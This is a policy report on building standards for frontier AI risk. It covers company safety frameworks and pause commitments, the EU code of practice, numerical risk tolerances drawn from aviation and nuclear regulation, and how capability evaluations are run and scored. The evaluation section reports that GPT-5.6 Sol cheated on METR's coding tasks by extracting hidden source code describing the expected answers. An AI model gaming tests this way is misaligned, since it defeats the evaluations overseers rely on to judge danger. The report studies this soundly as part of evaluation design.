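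The choice of baseline becomes more important as models improve. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by two percentage points over the previous one, and a company must act when a model adds at least five points to the baseline. The company will never have to act if it compares each model with the last one, but it will have to act at the third model if it compares each with the tools of 2021, because the total increase is then six points. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, the Oxford memo, notes that OpenAI explicitly assesses "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that Microsoft seems to do the same. A standard that used "marginal risk" without fixing the baseline would permit both methods.

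The higher thresholds differ too. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its upper weapons threshold at substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists to make a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. OpenAI's equivalent threshold covers help for a single expert, or a system that can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current ones do not.

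### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was always qualified. For example, the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to acceptable levels while the company prepared the full safeguards. But the promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

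Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Its main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

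The company also found it hard to specify protections in advance. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. The new policy requires a strong argument that the risk is under control, in place of fixed lists of future safeguards.

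Anthropic still has some duties to delay, but they depend on its competitors and apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

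In the earlier example, company A lost out by following a rule that B ignored. A conditional promise spares Anthropic that loss, but Anthropic admits that it often won't know what its competitors are doing. Neither duty applies if a close competitor has weak protections, or if Anthropic can't find out how strong they are, which is probably the most likely situation.

The meaning of the research threshold has also changed. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI assistance doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two used to. If a company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means growth of 81 times. In July, Anthropic added wording that excludes AI assistance that only restores the old pace. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut yearly growth to threefold and AI assistance brought it back to ninefold, the assistance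 would have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold, but it wouldn't count. Anthropic argues that AI that only offsets other slowdowns may not lead to runaway acceleration.

In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that figure compares the actual pace with what it would have been without AI, it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is close to its threshold. The pace would also have to be nearly double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

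### What the critics say, and what Anthropic did next

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, calling this a "moving goalpost". They urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Calvin also faults Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitment. The critics have a point, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and that is when Anthropic's promise no longer holds.

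In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security. No written commitment required either step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic hopes to formalise such steps over time.

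All this makes company practice an unstable base for a standard. In December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Institute had listed four of those eight companies as having weakened or withdrawn their pause pledges. Anthropic issued five editions of its policy between February and July, although some of the changes were minor.

The same problem would arise in court. A claimant suing over a model released in January 2026 could have told the jury that leading developers had promised to hold back unsafe models. Six months later, the defence could have answered that several had weakened that promise. A court could still find the new industry custom inadequate, but it would have less evidence of what a careful developer does.

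Anthropic's reasons for the change also support having a standard that binds its competitors as well. Anthropic says third parties should decide which safety arguments are good enough, ideally under regulation, and suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this sooner.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over about ten months and took comments on three drafts from developers, academics, civil society groups and others, more than 1,000 participants in all. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to do the following:

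1. Write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the risks. The list always includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, and the developer must look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Outside evaluators normally have to take part.
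4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and proceed only if they are.
5. Protect the model against misuse and theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on the market.
7. Assign responsibility within the company, keep monitoring the model, and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

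The fourth step doesn't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has a commitment in Europe that looks similar to the one it dropped in February. But the code largely lets the developer decide what "acceptable" means. The passage that METR quotes requires a developer to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A company could satisfy that passage by setting a tier at either a two-point or a thirty-point increase in amateurs' success with biological weapons. It would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, which could object.

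Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, though this carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity a harmonised standard would bring. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code therefore has far more legal force than any company framework, but it leaves the definition of acceptable risk almost as open.

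### How company frameworks compare with general risk standards

The Oxford memo compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

AI companies' frameworks and the ISO standards differ most in how they measure danger. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, an AI company might conclude that it has reached a threshold and needs certain safeguards. A risk manager using the ISO standards would also want to know how likely someone is to misuse the model and how severe the harm would be. According to the memo, the companies' frameworks rarely explain how a test result translates into likelihood or severity, or how to combine several results. It is also unclear whether a "High" rating for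 cyberattacks means the same amount of risk as a "High" rating for biological weapons.

The frameworks tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards set out a procedure for finding them. A fixed list helps a developer focus on the worst cases but may leave out new dangers. Meta partly avoids this problem by holding workshops with outside experts to identify new threats.

The standards are also stricter about reusing old evidence. A manufacturer can rely on the risk analysis of a similar medical device only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could create hazards. AI developers also compare new models with earlier ones, for instance to decide how much testing a new model needs, but according to the memo, it is unclear whether they make an equivalent check.

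The companies are ahead of general risk standards in other respects. Several of their frameworks use quick tests to decide when a model needs a deeper examination, which the standards rarely mention. Some also provide for outside stress-testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The memo recommends combining these features with the standards' more systematic approach.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened the company's promise to stop but addressed some of the memo's criticisms. The company must now publish a report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. This improves the assessment the company would use to decide whether to stop.

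### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades how well companies manage risk. For the summer 2026 edition, the Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, the experts considered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so.

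| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Having a framework does little to raise a company's grade. xAI has one, but the panel graded the company only slightly above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published none and owe their grades largely to Chinese regulation. METR found that xAI's framework contains both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but the Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. METR recorded which elements were present, while the panel judged whether they would work.

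Mistral signed the EU code and still received an F for its framework. This is possible because the code requires a developer to give its framework to the AI Office but allows it to publish much less.

The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. Each expert could weight the indicators differently, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Companies also get credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised, but that indicator falls under information sharing, so it should not have directly affected the framework grades.

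The panel wanted improvements to even the best frameworks. It advised Anthropic to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones linked to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

### What a committee could copy

A committee could write the procedural part of a standard from these texts fairly quickly. Most large developers have already accepted the duties involved in some form, so few could call them impractical.

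The same texts don't settle how safe a model has to be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company generally doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" for safety and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

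The companies' thresholds measure different things, so a committee can't reconcile them by averaging. It would first have to agree on what to measure and then decide how much of it to allow.

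## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A *risk acceptance criterion* is a stated limit on how likely or how severe a harm may be before an activity must stop or change. If a standard has none, a developer whose tests show that its model makes a biological attack somewhat easier must decide for itself whether that is too dangerous. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers already set a limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders mostly can't tell what it is.

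### How aviation and nuclear power set their limits

In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that a failure preventing an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the one-per-ten-million rate equally among them.

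Campos and colleagues convert the FAA's limit into one catastrophe per 114,155 years of continuous flying. That is correct for a single type of failure, but the target for all 100 types combined is about one catastrophe per 1,140 years.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But in 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, leading to a crash that killed 112 people.

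Nuclear regulators compare the risk from reactors with dangers people already face. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. The risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year when the commission set the goal, so a plant may add about 5 in 10 million a year.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and can stop reducing it only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

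Major reactor accidents are too rare to provide reliable rates, so nuclear engineers also estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. US regulators aim for less than one accident that damages a reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one core per 4,000 reactor-years. This difference is a reason for caution about the engineers' estimates, though the comparison is rough because the worldwide figure includes reactor designs that US regulators never approved.

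A committee writing an AI standard can't simply copy a risk threshold from another industry, because thresholds vary widely between industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of harm. Frontier developers' capability thresholds cover only what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how good society's defences are. If a developer gives a model to 50 vetted laboratories and later releases it to the public, the risk rises even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

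Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can test it. To estimate risk, a company would also need to know how many groups want to build a weapon and how competent they are, and governments hold much of that information.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both kinds of limit. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk to accept, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the trigger for safeguards.

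### The SaferAI framework

Campos and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Their framework links the two kinds of limit in four steps:

1. The developer sets a *risk tolerance*, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per year. If the severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a probability attached to a described event, such as a 10% annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
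2. It chooses a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and a threshold for it.
3. It pairs this with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work, and sets the level they must reach once the model crosses the danger threshold.
4. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the developer stops development until they can.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs protection against theft at level 3 out of 5. The protection is meant to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

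Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determine the third. With a stricter tolerance, the same model needs stronger safeguards. A developer with weak safeguards can stay within its tolerance only by building a less capable model. The SaferAI researchers think developers often face this choice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

The developer can also treat the tolerance as a total to divide among different dangers. US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, which were debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, found that AI companies tend to assess each risk separately in their frameworks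 and leave the overall level unstated. A model could therefore stay within separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control even though its total risk was more than the public would accept.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that groups around the world make 20 serious attempts at a biological attack each year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A new model without safeguards would raise that chance to 0.2%. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, so the model would add 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Suppose also that the tolerance is 0.001 additional successful attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years.

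Share of the added risk that safeguards must stop = 1 − (tolerance ÷ added risk) = 1 − (0.001 ÷ 0.02) = 95%

Safeguards that stopped 90% would let through twice the tolerated risk. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added successes per year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 | 95% |
| 10 attempts a year | 0.01 | 90% |
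| 40 attempts a year | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| The model raises the chance of success to only 0.11% | 0.002 | 50% |
| The model raises the chance of success to 1.1% | 0.2 | 99.5% |
| The model also encourages 20 extra attempts a year | 0.06 | 98.3% |
| The tolerance is 0.01 added successes a year | 0.02 | 50% |

Multiplying the number of attempts by ten has the same effect as multiplying the added chance of success by ten or dividing the tolerance by ten. The added chance probably matters most in practice, because it is the hardest to estimate. If intelligence agencies could estimate the number of attempts to within a factor of two, the answer would stay between 90% and 97.5%. If the estimate of the added chance could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 50% to 99.5%.

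Nobody can measure the added chance directly. Even if volunteers could safely attempt such an attack, a trial would need more than 11,000 people per group to get its margin of error down to 0.1 percentage points. Analysts therefore break the attack into steps, but a modest disagreement about each step can produce a large disagreement about the total. Suppose there are three steps, each with a 10% chance of success without the model, which gives 0.1% overall. If the model raises the chance at each step to 12.6%, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. If it raises each to 20%, the overall chance is 0.8%, and the safeguards have to stop 99.3% of the added risk.

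The example also leaves out how many people each attack would kill. Multiplying probability by severity would account for this, but it would treat a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths the same as a one in a million chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the second worse. Regulators more often set several limits, each a maximum probability for a given number of deaths.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to bind anyone

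SaferAI's researchers have tried to produce real estimates of this kind for cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help with one type of attack. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also tried using language models as estimators, and had one expert look for implausible answers. They then ran simulations that drew values from the estimated ranges to get a spread of possible losses.

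*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no agreement on the best way to do this. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes that way, because none has happened. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, as in the hydraulics calculation, but a language model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Attackers also change their methods, so models built on past data soon go out of date, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. Several of Jackson's co-authors work at SaferAI, which promotes this kind of modelling, so these doubts are more convincing.

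Analysts can only include the routes to harm that they think of, so many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. This matters more when an estimate is below the tolerance, because the true risk may still be above it. If an estimate exceeds the tolerance even though it leaves out some routes, a regulator has good reason to stop the release, provided the inputs are sound.

Supporters of numerical limits reply that every release accepts some level of risk, whether or not anybody writes it down. If a company sets its limit in advance, it can't see a high estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the total estimate.

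They also think that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not settle them. For example, a company that exceeded a limit might have to notify a regulator or bring in outside evaluators. A safety margin, which the EU code of practice requires, would also help. If the true added chance of success in the example could be three times the best estimate, a cautious developer would make sure its safeguards stopped 98.3% of the added risk instead of 95%.

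The estimates are probably good enough to justify requiring developers to produce them, publish them and respond to unfavourable ones, but a favourable estimate doesn't prove that a developer's model is safe.

### Who should set the limit

Engineers can estimate how far a safeguard reduces a risk, but this gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Companies profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Campos et al. and Koessler et al. conclude that regulators should set the limit on acceptable risk.

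Legislatures rarely set numerical risk limits themselves. The US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants and left the details to a specialist commission. Britain's Parliament required employers in 1974 to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators later worked out figures. These phrases are as vague as "reasonable care", but in each case an expert agency turned them into something operators could use. No US agency is responsible for doing this for frontier models.

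A regulator could set a numerical limit on risk more legitimately than a standards committee could, with the committee specifying how developers calculate the risk. Most committee members answer to the organisations that employ them, and a body run by the developers would have even less claim to speak for the public.

Until a regulator sets a risk tolerance, SaferAI's researchers want each developer to set and document its own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. If developers published these tolerances, outsiders could at least see when one company accepted ten times as much risk as another.

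### Absolute and marginal risk

The worked example included only marginal risk, which here means the attacks that the model added. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI. The increase still has to be stated as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Deciding what to measure the increase against is harder. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.04 a year. Withdrawing either model alone would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other one. Each model therefore passes the test if the baseline includes the other, even though together they add 20 times the tolerated amount.

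A competitor's model can still be a relevant comparison, because expensive safeguards on one model may protect very few people if anyone can already download another that gives the same help. But this is a reason to have a rule that covers both developers.

European transport regulation has a principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the best existing one. This works fairly well for trains, because a new train usually replaces an old one. But people can often still use older AI models after a new one is released, so the total risk can grow even if each new model is no riskier than the last.

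A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would prevent this drift. But Jackson and colleagues warn that attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find as people use AI for more of their work. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and deny them AI to get a baseline. A regulator could also set one limit for all frontier models together and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided their limit among 100 types of failure.

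### How to weigh the benefits

A regulator can account for a technology's benefits by setting a looser risk limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenues to calculate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work poorly for AI, because revenue doesn't capture much of the value of a scientific discovery.

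Even with good figures, a simple comparison of benefits and harms can mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model in the worked example would save 300 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and that each successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would cause an expected 200 deaths a year, for a net gain of 100 lives. With safeguards that stopped 95% of the added risk but blocked some useful research, it might save 290 lives and cause 10 expected deaths, for a net gain of 280. Releasing the model without safeguards passes a cost-benefit test but is still clearly the wrong choice. The ALARP rule addresses this problem by requiring further reductions in risk unless the burden of making them would be far too great.

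The result also depends on the added chance of success, which is the least certain number. If that chance were ten times higher, the model without safeguards would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year. An upper limit on risk, regardless of the benefits, gives some protection against underestimating it. The limit also protects people who would bear the risk without sharing in the benefits.

### Which disagreements more research could settle

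Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems in AI risk management into three types. In some cases the science is missing. In others, AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management. In the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well.

| Type of problem | Examples that affect a limit on risk |
|---|---|
| Missing science | Risk models leave out routes to harm and the links between them; new safeguards have little track record |
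| Conflict with established practice | Developers set limits on capability instead of harm; nobody has an agreed way to add up different AI risks |
| Poor implementation | Companies measure marginal risk against different baselines; they apply their thresholds inconsistently |

Ziosi and colleagues list standards bodies among those who should work on each of the conflicts and implementation problems in the table, but not on the missing science. A committee could, for example, choose a common baseline without waiting for better risk models. But treating the baseline as only an implementation problem may be optimistic, because a company that compares its models with its competitors' has a commercial reason to oppose a fixed baseline if its next model would fail the test.

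The tolerance itself doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types. Better research might show that a model adds 0.002 attacks a year instead of 0.02, but it couldn't show whether one extra attack every 1,000 years is acceptable. Aviation regulators also had to make a choice their data couldn't settle. They assumed a round number, 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, and manufacturers still design to the limit derived from it.

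## Measuring whether a model is dangerous

A limit on risk has no effect until someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Evaluators get from a test to a verdict in five steps, and their choices at each step can change the verdict.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What a standard would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | Picks questions or exercises that represent the dangerous ability | Which tasks count, and who may see them beforehand |
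| Draw out the ability | Adjusts instructions, tools and settings until the model does its best | How hard to try, and with what software |
| Score | Decides which attempts succeeded | How to treat cheating and repeated attempts |
| Compare with people | Finds out what people can do without the model | Who the people are, and what help they get |
| Infer the risk | Works out what the result means outside the test | How much evidence it takes to call a model dangerous or safe |

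### Choosing the tasks

It is fairly easy to specify a test for a product with one purpose. In comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) gave the example of software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a committee can write down what it should do and how it might fail. But people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and nobody can list all its dangerous abilities in advance.

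Even when testers know which ability worries them, they usually can't test it directly. They can't let volunteers build a chemical weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use exam questions. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions concern chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried them on about 30 models, which generally got about half right, and the best got about 67%. These scores measure useful chemical knowledge, but a regulator can't tell from them how much closer a model brings an amateur to a weapon.

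Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. NIST took the same approach in July, when it launched a programme that grades models on data it withholds from developers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme starts with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it probably won't produce results on weapons soon. Secrecy is awkward for a standards body because a standard could explain how to build and guard a test but couldn't include the questions, and outsiders would have to trust whoever kept them.

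Tests also become less useful over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes new benchmarks as "regularly introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated". A test is saturated when all the best models score near the top, so a standard that names a particular test needs a rule for replacing it.

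### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to measure how efficiently a model learns. ARC-AGI-3 tests capability rather than danger, but danger tests can have the same problem.

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software around the model, and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

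| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

News coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with OpenAI's features to the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and its reasoning switched off than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort.

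OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described the problem in July 2026. Two settings raised Sol's score on the public version of the games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a high score on this benchmark, so it had a reason to look for better settings. A developer testing its model for weapons skills has the opposite incentive, because a higher score may delay the release.

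ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while a company's own features show what its model can do at its best. The model's best performance matters more for measuring danger, since an attacker would use whatever features were available. A standard would therefore have to require a minimum effort from testers. It would also have to specify when they can stop, because they could always try another prompt.

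Testers can also overestimate a model if they keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. In its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES) counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final score.

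This protection makes the result less precise. If testers kept 150 of Scale's 600 chemistry questions for the final score, a result of 67% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with less than four points for all 600. A threshold at 70% would then be hard to apply. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of questions kept matters more than the share.

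### Scoring, and what to do about cheating

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Which figure to report depends on how many attempts a person misusing the model would get. A hacker may be able to try many times without anyone noticing, while someone handling dangerous chemicals may get only one attempt.

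Cheating has an even larger effect. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

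The next table compares the three estimates with a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, or one working week.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Has the model reached 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

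The scoring rule alone determines whether the model meets the threshold. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because cheating doesn't show that it can't do the task. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a worrying skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the range is more than five years of full-time work.

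METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on the time horizon test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

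METR also thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore use the same tasks and scoring rule and still get different results, unless the standard also specified the instructions.

### Comparing the model with people

"Human level" can mean different things on the same test. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol's score of 38.3% is a little below that average and far below what people can do at their best.

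For dangerous abilities, the more useful comparison is between people who have the model and people who don't. Evaluators call the difference *uplift*, and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

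The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and asked them to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers arranged for them to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

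The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates also made it harder for the trial to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they planned.

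This range is too wide to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a standard treated a model as dangerous if it doubled a beginner's chance of success on a typical task. The best estimate is well below doubling, but the range runs from cutting the chance by a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

A threshold in percentage points would not help. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for the three central tasks together by 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, the change could be anywhere from a drop of about two percentage points to a rise of about nine, with a best estimate of a rise of about two.

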